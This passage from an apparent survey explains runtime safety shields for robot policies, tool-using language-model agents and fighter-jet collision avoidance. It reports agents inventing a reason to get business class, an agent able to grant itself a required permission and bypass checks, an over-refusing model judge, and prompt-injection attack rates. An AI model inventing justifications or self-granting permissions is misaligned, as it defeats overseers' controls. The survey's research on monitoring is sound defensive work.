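Here c_R and c_O are the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, n is a unit vector pointing roughly from the obstacle to the gripper, and the matrices Q_R and Q_O describe the shapes of the ellipsoids. The square roots measure how far each ellipsoid extends from its centre along n. If the centres are 20 cm apart along n and the ellipsoids extend 8 cm and 5 cm, the margin is 7 cm.

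The margin at the next step must be at least (1 − γ)h. With γ = 0.2, that is 5.6 cm, so the gripper may come up to 1.4 cm closer. The shield executes the motion closest to the proposed one that meets this condition for every obstacle, or stops the robot if no motion does. Because the calculation involves approximations, Park and colleagues treat h as a practical margin, not a proof of safety. The process takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds between commands. Most of that time is spent locating the objects, while reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond.

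The tests used SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to tasks such as picking up and placing household objects. Park and colleagues compared their shield with one that received the true position of a single obstacle at the start and never updated it. The task policy was π0.5, and each task was run for 50 episodes. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Each cell contains the success rate, the collision rate and the safe-success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

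| Obstacle | No shield | True position at the start | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside the target | 55.0%, 87.6%, 11.5% | 73.0%, 17.8%, 63.1% | 67.5%, 23.6%, 59.9% |
| in the robot's path | 57.8%, 77.0%, 20.0% | 67.8%, 23.9%, 55.6% | 71.1%, 31.3%, 53.8% |
| moving | 69.4%, 76.3%, 21.4% | 63.5%, 70.8%, 25.5% | 69.1%, 26.9%, 55.8% |

With stationary obstacles, the informed shield had 6 to 7 percentage points fewer collisions than the one that relied on cameras, but its safe-success rate was only 2 to 3 points higher. When the obstacle moved, the informed shield's information went out of date within seconds, and it did little better than no shield. The experiment didn't include a shield that received true positions at every step, so it can't show how much perception errors reduce the shield's performance when obstacles move.

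The attention-guided shield also depends on the policy it supervises. If π0.5 goes for the wrong object, the shield stops protecting that object. In 80 episodes of long tasks, Park and colleagues found that early attention to the correct object predicted success well, so the signal tends to be weakest when the policy is about to fail. The shield protects only the gripper, and the robot's elbow sometimes hit things.

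### Covering the whole arm

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney et al., 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. Its shield divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to obtain a smooth function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The shield uses this function as the barrier function for hundreds of points on the arm's surface. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of these points so that no obstacle can slip between the points. It also adds points around any object the robot grasps.

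Smaller cells are more accurate but take longer to update. With 1 cm cells throughout a workspace 2.4 metres on each side, one update takes 262 milliseconds. The researchers therefore use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, which reduces the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

They compared their shield with VLSA, which protects only the gripper, on the SafeLIBERO tasks with stationary obstacles. The task policy was again π0.5, and each row covers 1,600 episodes. This study counted collisions and successes differently from Park and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

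| Protected parts | Success | Collision | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.1% | 76.9% | 18.3% |
| gripper (VLSA) | 68.1% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| arm | 52.2% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| arm and held object | 55.5% | 8.8% | 52.1% |

The full shield had a third as many collisions as VLSA and about the same rate of safe success. It completed fewer tasks overall, because π0.5 sometimes kept reaching for an object that the shield blocked it from touching, or needed a long detour that it did not plan. The full shield's safe-success rate was higher than VLSA's in long tasks with several stages (50.2% compared with 26.0%), but lower in tasks that varied the target object (38.2% compared with 55.0%).

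In this test, VLSA received the obstacle's identity from the simulator and the full shield had noise-free sensor data, so the comparison leaves out most perception errors. The remaining collisions involved obstacles the cameras never captured, objects that slipped in the gripper, and flaws in how the simulator handles contact.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their shield on a real Franka arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the safety function stayed positive throughout. This shows that the system runs fast enough on real equipment, but the study gives no success or collision rates for this test. Neither study reports an intervention rate.

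### Hazards without a shape

Some failures are hard to describe as a distance between solids. An open bag of sweets will spill if a robot lifts it from the wrong end, but it is difficult to write an equation that predicts when. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead learn the dynamics from recordings. They train a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts the next latent state for any action. Their shield, a latent safety filter, applies reachability analysis to these predictions.

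People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) that should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Its training minimises

average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

where δ is a positive constant. With δ = 1, a safe image with a margin of 0.4 adds a loss of 0.6, while a failed image with a margin of −1.2 adds nothing. The constant prevents the classifier from giving every image a margin of zero.

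The classifier recognises a spill only once it is visible. To detect that one has become unavoidable, a second network learns the value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. If nothing has spilled yet and the margin is 0.8, but even the best action leads to a state with value −0.3, then V(z) is −0.3 and the robot can no longer prevent the spill. The training program runs reinforcement learning inside the world model, so it needs no further spills in the real world. To make the learning converge, it uses a discounted version of the equation:

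V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

The same training produces a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. At runtime, the world model predicts the result of the proposed action. The robot executes that action if the predicted state's value is above a threshold (0.3 for the bag) and otherwise follows the fallback policy.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Nakamura and colleagues compared their shield with a safety critic trained by the same rule as Recovery RL's. Both used the same world model, and the task policy was a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning. Each row covers 50 runs.

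| Shield | Safe success | Block knocked over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The safety critic was very sensitive to its threshold. The latent filter had 10 failures and the critic had 14 at its better setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

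On a real Franka arm, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which people deliberately spilled some. They then applied the shield to a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the shield and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. A better policy spilled a single sweet in one of 15 runs with or without the shield, so the shield did not hinder it.

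The shield also worked with other colours of Skittles bag and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held sweets of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues think the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model had no data on how they would move.

### Exact positions against images

Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle to measure how much worse a shield performs when it relies on images. One shield received the car's true position and direction and the true equations of motion. The other received an image and the direction, and learned the rest from 2,000 random drives. The first shield's fallback policy avoided a crash from 246 of the 250 starting points where one was avoidable, and the image-based shield's policy did so from 240.

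The gap was larger in harder tasks. Tabbara and colleagues trained filters that take a safety rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box", and compared versions given exact object positions with versions given images. The image-based filter used the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, but the task policy was a hand-coded controller that ignored the rule. In two tasks, the robot had to move a block or wipe a table without hitting the named objects. In the other two, it had to stack blocks in a given order, with a rule naming the block to grasp next.

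The table gives results for 50 simulated scenes per task. Each cell lists the success rate, the share of runs that broke the rule and, for the shielded versions, the intervention rate. For the first two tasks, breaking the rule means a collision. For stacking, it also includes runs in which the robot never grasped a block.

| Task | No shield | Exact positions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| move a block | 100%, 76% | 60%, 46%, 8.8% | 40%, 46%, 18.4% |
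| wipe the table | 62%, 84% | 8.6%, 48%, 19.4% | 6.4%, 72%, 12.5% |
| stack three blocks | 0%, 100% | 48%, 18%, 18.6% | 52%, 20%, 31.6% |
| stack four blocks | 0%, 100% | 14%, 6%, 32.7% | 0%, 36%, 68.8% |

The two versions performed about equally at stacking three blocks, except in how often they intervened. When moving a block, they had the same number of collisions, but the image-based shield intervened twice as often and the robot finished less often. When wiping, the image-based shield intervened less and allowed more collisions, so it probably missed dangers. In the last task, it overrode the controller on more than two-thirds of steps, so it was choosing most of the robot's actions.

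Shields given exact positions were still unreliable, with collision rates of 46% and 48%, so some of the problem must lie in the learned value function or the fallback policy. The image-based version was also trained on safety margins that the simulator computed from exact distances, so it lacked exact information only in its inputs at runtime.

### Changing the rule at runtime

Most shields need retraining when the rule changes. A filter that takes the rule as an input can apply a new one immediately, if it has learned what the words refer to. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether their filter had learned this by placing two objects in a scene and naming one as the obstacle. The robot hit the named object in 26% of runs when the controller steered towards it, and touched the other object in 74% of runs when the controller steered towards that one, so the filter did distinguish between them.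 With objects that were not in its training data, collisions with the named object rose to 52%.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a situation to avoid, such as clutter in a certain part of a table, by supplying an image of it. This helps when a hazard is hard to describe in words. The filter measures the similarity between the current latent state and that of the image, and keeps it below a limit. Users set the limit by labelling pairs of images as similar or not. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, so the filter is trained on many different rules. Agrawal and colleagues report that it performs about as well on a given rule as a filter trained for that rule alone.

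Designers would also like to automate the labelling of failures used to train a filter. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could tell if a robot had disturbed a named object, using 250 images of failures and 250 of safe situations. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. Several models labelled almost every image safe. A filter trained on such labels would learn to treat many failures as safe, so people or a simulator still have to provide the labels.

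### When the world model is wrong

A latent safety filter can be no better than its world model's predictions. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model of the car on data without right turns. The filter was too cautious, because it classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Missing data can also make a filter too optimistic. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden area. When they used it to predict a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The value equation makes such errors worse by taking the maximum over actions, which favours actions whose predicted results are safer than the real ones.

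Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. Some disagreement comes from ordinary randomness, such as the bounce of a block, which more data would not remove. The method subtracts an estimate of this and keeps the rest, u, as a measure of what the model has not learned. It then replaces the margin in the value equation with

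min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the largest acceptable uncertainty. A transition with u above ε now counts as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to stay away from states that lead to one. SEVI, the shield for plugging in a USB connector, also overrides uncertain actions, but it does not plan ahead to avoid uncertainty in this way.

To set ε, Seo and colleagues use recordings held out of training. For each recording, they find the uncertainty level that 95% of its steps stay below. With 100 recordings, ε is the 96th smallest of these levels. A new recording of the same kind will have at least 95% of its steps below ε with a probability of at least 95%. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones. If even the fallback policy's action is too uncertain, the robot halts and waits for a person.

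In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Shield | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe, randomness included | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

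UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the original filter, but intervened five times as often. The version that did not subtract randomness had slightly fewer failures but left many more tasks unfinished. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings of Jenga play in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. The recorded actions don't change after an override, so the test measures how well the filter prevents accidents, not whether a policy could still finish the task.

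Several networks can also agree on the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, gave the simulated car a slippery patch on which it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit the obstacle. Their remedy is to compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. The distance between the predicted and observed latent states is the error, and the shield uses recent errors to choose a radius r. It then replaces the value of the next predicted state ẑ with the worst value nearby:

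V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

The radius starts at a maximum that the designers calibrate in advance. Later it follows a percentile of the recorded errors, initially the 80th. In the experiments, each error larger than the radius raised the percentile by 4 points, and each smaller one lowered it by 1. The shield becomes cautious soon after the predictions go wrong and relaxes when they improve. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but not on how often the robot fails. The proof also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and overrides can make them differ. Because the shield reacts only after observing an error, a sudden first error can still cause an accident.

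Cao and Bansal tested four shields on a real Franka arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each shield in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, all four shields prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter prevented hardly any, while UNISafe and the new method still prevented many. When the shields received images that were two-thirds of a second old, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the next best shield.

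UNISafe was the safest method in a simulated task when the researchers disturbed the world model, but it often stalled the robot. The new method also left more tasks unfinished under those conditions. Cao and Bansal attribute this to the task policy, which had never learned to resume after an override.

### When the shield leads the policy astray

A pretrained policy can fail after an override even if the shield works perfectly, because moving the arm aside to avoid an obstacle gives the cameras a view that was not in the training recordings. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a real Franka arm with π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The geometric shield was modelled on VLSA.

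Each policy was trained on 200 demonstrations per task. All training sets shared 50 ordinary demonstrations, which took the direct path. The other 150 in each set were all of one kind: more ordinary demonstrations, paths that were curved or shifted to the left or right with no obstacle present, or paths over or around an actual obstacle. The table gives safe-success rates over 20 runs.

| Task and policy | No shield, ordinary | Shield, ordinary | Shield, varied paths | Shield, avoidance |
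|---|---|---|---|---|
| sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| sponge, GR00T | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| drawer, GR00T | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without a shield, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, although it still completed the task in 30% to 70% of them. With a shield, there were no collisions in 240 runs. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the true collision rate in similar conditions could still be as high as about 1%. But with the shield, the success rate of π0.5 with ordinary demonstrations fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task.

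Shields on SafeLIBERO raised π0.5's overall success rate, so this problem doesn't always occur. It was probably severe here because every run required a detour that the ordinary demonstrations did not include.

Varied demonstrations solved most of the problem without any more data. People did not have to predict the obstacles, because curved and shifted paths worked nearly as well as demonstrations of real avoidance. Huang and colleagues prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states a shielded robot visits if the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the old ones. Designers can't check this condition in advance, because those states depend on the policy, the shield and the surroundings.

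Varied demonstrations also helped with obstacles of new sizes, types and positions, raising safe success by at least 20 percentage points over ordinary ones with the same shield. The benefit transferred between tasks too. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations alone. A team might therefore need varied demonstrations for only some of a robot's tasks, although 20 runs on one pair of tasks are limited evidence.

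The policies still needed the shield after training on the demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles, but in only 50% with unfamiliar ones. For the π0.5 policy trained on avoidance, the rate fell from 65% to 35%.

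## Shields on language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent carries out a request by calling tools, which are programs it runs by writing their names and arguments, as in refund(order 1182, $80). The language model is the task policy, and each tool call is an action. The state includes the database records, the conversation, and earlier calls and their results. The shield sits between the model and the tools, so a call runs only if the shield allows it.

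When the shield blocks a call, it can refuse without explanation, say which rule the call broke, suggest a corrected call or ask a person to decide. The fallback is usually to do nothing, which is safe in most office work because records stay the same until someone changes them, but it can leave the job unfinished. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites a proof that a monitor that can only stop a run enforces exactly the safety properties. To enforce more, such as a duty to send a receipt, the monitor must be able to suppress or insert actions.

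### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund a delivered order once, to the original payment method, for at most the price paid, and only after the customer has confirmed the details. With O for "at some earlier step", the rule is

G( refund(o, x, m) → delivered(o) ∧ x ≤ price(o) ∧ m = paid_with(o) ∧ O confirmed(o, x, m) ∧ ¬O refunded(o) )

where o is the order, x the amount and m the payment method. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a shield that can enforce rules of this kind.

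A customer who paid $80 by card asks for a refund on order 1182, and the model proposes to refund $80 to a gift card. The shield fetches the order from the shop's database instead of relying on the model's description of it. The order was delivered, the amount doesn't exceed the price, and no one has already refunded it. However, the payment method is wrong and the customer hasn't confirmed. The shield blocks the call and returns the two failed conditions with a hint to ask the customer.

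The customer then confirms a refund of $80 to the card. The shield records this confirmation as valid for one use, with that order, amount and method. When the model proposes the corrected call, the shield allows it and logs it before the tool runs. If the payment system stops responding and the model tries again, the shield refuses the second call because the first may have gone through.

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all the checks run without an error. The last condition matters for rules such as "no earlier refund". If the refund log is missing, LeanGuard refuses the call, while a check that treated the missing log as empty would allow it.

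### Written rules, extracted rules and a model as judge

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule runs when the agent transfers money and, if the recipient is not a family member, asks the user to confirm. In tests, hand-written rules caught over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in a set of robot tasks, and the checks took only milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules instead, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of hazardous actions.

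Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use a model to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into temporal logic. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, each gets a learned weight θ. If an action breaks one rule and not acting would break none, the difference between the shield's scores for acting and not acting is

(e^(−θ) − 1) / (e^(−θ) + 1)

This is −0.10 for a weight of 0.2 and −0.91 for a weight of 3. With a tolerance of 0.2, the shield would allow the first action and block the second. The weights reduce false alarms, but they also make the shield allow some rule violations that it detects. The shield caught 90.1% of rule violations and had a false positive rate of 4.8%.

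A third option is to have another model read the policy and judge each call, as the shield DynaGuard does. Progent is a hybrid in which a model writes rules for each task and may revise them during it, while ordinary software enforces them.

| Shield | Order of calls | Argument values | Free text | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand-written rules | if the author includes it | yes | keyword checks | no rule for a hazard |
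| extracted rules | yes | yes | a model turns text into facts | missing or mistranslated rule |
| model as judge | yes, unreliably | yes, unreliably | yes | inconsistent verdicts |

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches with a shield that also guides the agent. One model translates a manual into rules, a second writes and labels example runs to test the rules, and a third settles disagreements. Software then compiles the rules about the order of calls into a two-player game, much as it does for the water tank. At each step, the shield identifies which calls would break a rule and which would bring the task closer to completion. It can suggest an allowed call and usually prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unfulfilled.

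MENTOR has two versions. The prompt version sends the model advice as text. The token version changes the model's token probabilities while the model writes a tool call, masking unsafe tool names and making useful ones more likely.

The researchers tested the shields on four groups of 43 to 57 tasks and ran each task five times. The table gives the share of runs that passed the benchmark's compliance check, averaged over four open-weight models.

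| Shield | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| MENTOR, prompt | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |
| MENTOR, token | 69% | 70% | 49% | 63% |

In every group, the judge did worse on average than no shield. In one run it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread a rule about asking the customer for confirmation. It wasn't shown the calls it had already blocked, so it kept repeating the same explanation.

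In a flight-booking task where business class required an urgent reason, Progent checked only the type of each argument, so it let agents request business class and invent a reason. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses the same problem by tracking the agent's progress through a workflow and pointing out missing steps before the agent proposes the final call.

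AgentSpec's rules in this comparison came from MENTOR's own translation process, so the test provides little evidence about rules written by human experts. It does show that shields built from the same manual by the same rule writer can perform very differently. The benefit was smaller for some stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 67% of single airline runs with or without the prompt shield, although the share of tasks it passed all five times rose from 55% to 64%.

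MENTOR also depends on a model that turns free text into facts at runtime. When GPT-4.1 did this, the Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. When Qwen3 did it instead, the figure fell to 5%, well below the agent's result without a shield.

Some benchmarks make unshielded agents look better than they are. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer of the SOP-Bench benchmark ignored the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 agent's "successful" patient registration runs, the agent had registered a patient with details that did not match its own lookups.

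### Rules that remember earlier calls

*Sapien* (2026) illustrates the need for memory with the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools can restrict the agent to viewing transactions and sending money, but it doesn't determine the right recipient. Fixed limits on the arguments don't help either, because the agent learns the recipient and amount only by reading the transactions. *LedgerAgent* (2026) stores tool results in a structured record and checks later calls against it.

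*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of giving rules memory by replaying recorded runs of GPT-4o, some of which included hostile instructions as a test. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting files or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 runs in which the hostile instruction had succeeded, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, as a rule without memory would.

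In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees not seen earlier in the account data caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. Only 25 of the banking runs were harmless, but tracking earlier payees also reduced false alarms in 700 harmless runs pooled from many models.

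A shield with memory needs reliable records. When the researchers tampered with the history, the payee rule missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. When the rule accepted a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had made, that share fell to zero, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms.

A second study, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), found a larger benefit from memory. In one scenario, an agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo notes and orders the crossing. Each call is acceptable alone, but crossing under the marking with ammunition on board breaks the rules. Detecting the violation requires access to the earlier calls, the aircraft's location and the text of the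 cargo notes.

The study used nine sequences of calls that led to a violation and nine harmless ones. A shield that checked only the current call missed 67% of the violations and refused a call in 33% of the harmless sequences. The full shield, which combined history, location and text, made no errors on these sequences or on 400 randomly varied ones in each of two settings. However, the researchers designed the violations around the rules they were testing and built the simpler shield themselves, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

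### What a guard costs in finished tasks

Sankar and colleagues measured LeanGuard's effect on task success with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted 278 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, with another model playing the customer. A language model separately checked for violations of the full written policy, including parts that the formal rules left out.

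| Guard | Task success | Executed calls that broke a formal rule | Runs flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.7% | at least 33 | 9.7% |
| bare refusal | 68.9% | 0 | 5.6% |
| refusal with feedback | 70.9% | 0 | 6.5% |

The drop with bare refusals was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the drop with feedback was not (p = 0.21). If the runs are independent, a 90% confidence interval for the change with feedback runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of 1. The advantage of feedback over bare refusals could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

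Results differed widely between domains. With feedback, success rose by about 2.5 points in airlines and telecoms but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail. One retail rule was stricter than the shop's policy and blocked 158 calls across the two guarded conditions, which may explain part of the drop.

The 33 violations occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs, or 2%. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had agreed to each change. LeanGuard's zeros follow from its design, since the measure uses the same rules the shield enforces.

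The shield reduced task success much more in a second benchmark, where it let the agent read records but not change them. The success rate of hostile instructions given directly to the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, task success stayed at about 75%. Most of the overall loss therefore came from withholding permissions that the tasks needed.

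### After a refusal

Agents often repeat a refused call. In the customer-service tests, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. These shares are low partly because many refused actions should never have gone ahead. Of 1,613 refusals under the policy, 153 were for actions that were not allowed at all and 191 were for actions already completed. Another 298 were for actions that needed an earlier step, such as verifying the customer's identity, and 185 were for actions that needed the customer's approval.

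Changing an argument would have fixed 252 of the refused calls. LeanGuard can search for such a correction, as projection does, and prove that the rules allow it. It found a correction for 88 of the 252, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search only after the tests, so they don't know how much it would have helped the agents.

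Shields can also refuse calls from agents that would have done nothing wrong. In the military planning study, Kekatos and colleagues ran a small language model for 12 episodes in each of four conditions, with and without the shield and with and without hostile instructions. The model never reached a forbidden state with the shield. Without the shield, it reached one in 6 of 12 episodes with hostile instructions and in 1 of 12 without them. The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode with hostile instructions and 4.6 without them. The model could try another route after a refusal, so a refused call didn't necessarily mean a failed task. These averages are rough because each comes from only 12 episodes.

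A larger experiment used a scripted planner that had no information about the rules. Across 400 episodes, the shield reduced the share with violations from 77% to zero and the share with a completed delivery from 100% to 85%. The planner recovered in 80.5% of the episodes that included a refusal, typically with two extra tool calls. It gave up only when it could reach no permitted destination, so the lost deliveries could not have been made within the rules.

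A refusal also affects what the agent tries next. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that had to repair a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. The repair needed several actions. When a shield allowed only actions that removed every overload, the grid recovered in none of 21 episodes, because the shield refused every intermediate step.

A shield that limited the total overload recovered at most 9 of the 21 episodes. The total can fall even when an action makes one line much worse. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1. Zhou and colleagues propose a shield that simulates each action and allows it if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than a small tolerance. It recovered all 21 episodes, while the agent without a shield recovered only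 one. On a wider set of 120 episodes, the shield based on the total recovered 96 and the new one recovered all 120.

### What a proof about the rules establishes

Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They proved that LeanGuard allows a tool call only when the formal rules permit it. If the database information is correct and every call that matters passes through the shield, the agent can't carry out a call that the rules forbid.

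The proof doesn't establish that the formal rules match the written policy. A language model drafted LeanGuard's 45 customer-service rules, and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the policy that a shield can enforce by checking tool calls, so a harmful reply in plain text can still get through. Similarly, agreement with a set of example runs doesn't prove that MENTOR's rules are a complete translation. The risk certificates that Baheri and Wei compute from estimated transitions also depend on a human-written list of possible outcomes.

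The language model that checked LeanGuard's runs flagged 97 calls in the runs with feedback, all of which LeanGuard had allowed. These calls give some idea of how much the rules left out. LeanGuard had no relevant rule for 34 of them. Some of the 34 involved a requirement missing from the formal rules, such as when to transfer a customer to a human, and others involved matters that the written policy didn't regulate. The rules did cover the subjects of another 60 calls. The checker flagged some of these by mistake because it didn't have access to facts such as a customer's location abroad. In others, LeanGuard had relied on a faulty record of the customer's consent.

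A shield with correct rules can still fail if the agent can bypass its checks. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools in their own system that could place a protected record in a forbidden location without triggering the relevant check. The agent could also grant itself the permission that a rule required. They fixed the first problem by testing every tool that could place a record, and the second by recording who issued each permission and ignoring those issued by the agent.

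## Override systems in flight and in industry

Aircraft and industrial plants also use override systems in everyday operation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets is a well-known example. It overrides a human pilot, not a learned policy, so its record is evidence about monitors and fallback maneuvers but not about how a neural network behaves when such a system overrides it.

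### Pulling up at the last moment

A pilot who faints in a tight turn, or loses track of which way is up, can fly an undamaged jet into the ground. DefenceTalk, a military news site, quotes a test engineer who counted 34 such crashes of U.S. Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in autumn 2014. Its technicians were still maintaining the system in spring 2026, according to the Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

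The F-16's collision-avoidance software combines a digital map of the terrain with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts an imminent crash, the flight controls roll the jet upright and pull up. The system scans the terrain around the jet's current and projected path, and starts the recovery at the last moment when it can still avoid the ground (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*).

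That instant depends on how much height the aircraft needs to recover. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), on a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan, gives figures for a jet diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots. If the pilot levels the wings and immediately pulls 7 g, or seven times the force of gravity, the jet needs about 2,000 feet to recover. At 4 g it needs 3,500 to 4,000 feet. The jet loses about 650 feet per second in such a dive, so a system that used the gentler pull would have to intervene two or three seconds earlier.

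Those seconds matter because fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever the aircraft neared the ground would stop them from doing their job. The U.S. Air Force requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, which covers similar systems for light aircraft, ranks "Do No Harm" as the most important requirement: the system must not make flying less safe. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) evaluates a version for light aircraft on both collision protection and nuisance activations.

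Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness. The jet was passing 12,320 feet when the instructor first called for a recovery, and two seconds later it was at 10,800 feet with its nose 55 degrees down. The instructor was making a third call when Auto GCAS began to pull up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with the jet losing about 900 feet per second. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* reports two other cases in which unconscious pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete the recovery. The system had taken over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other.

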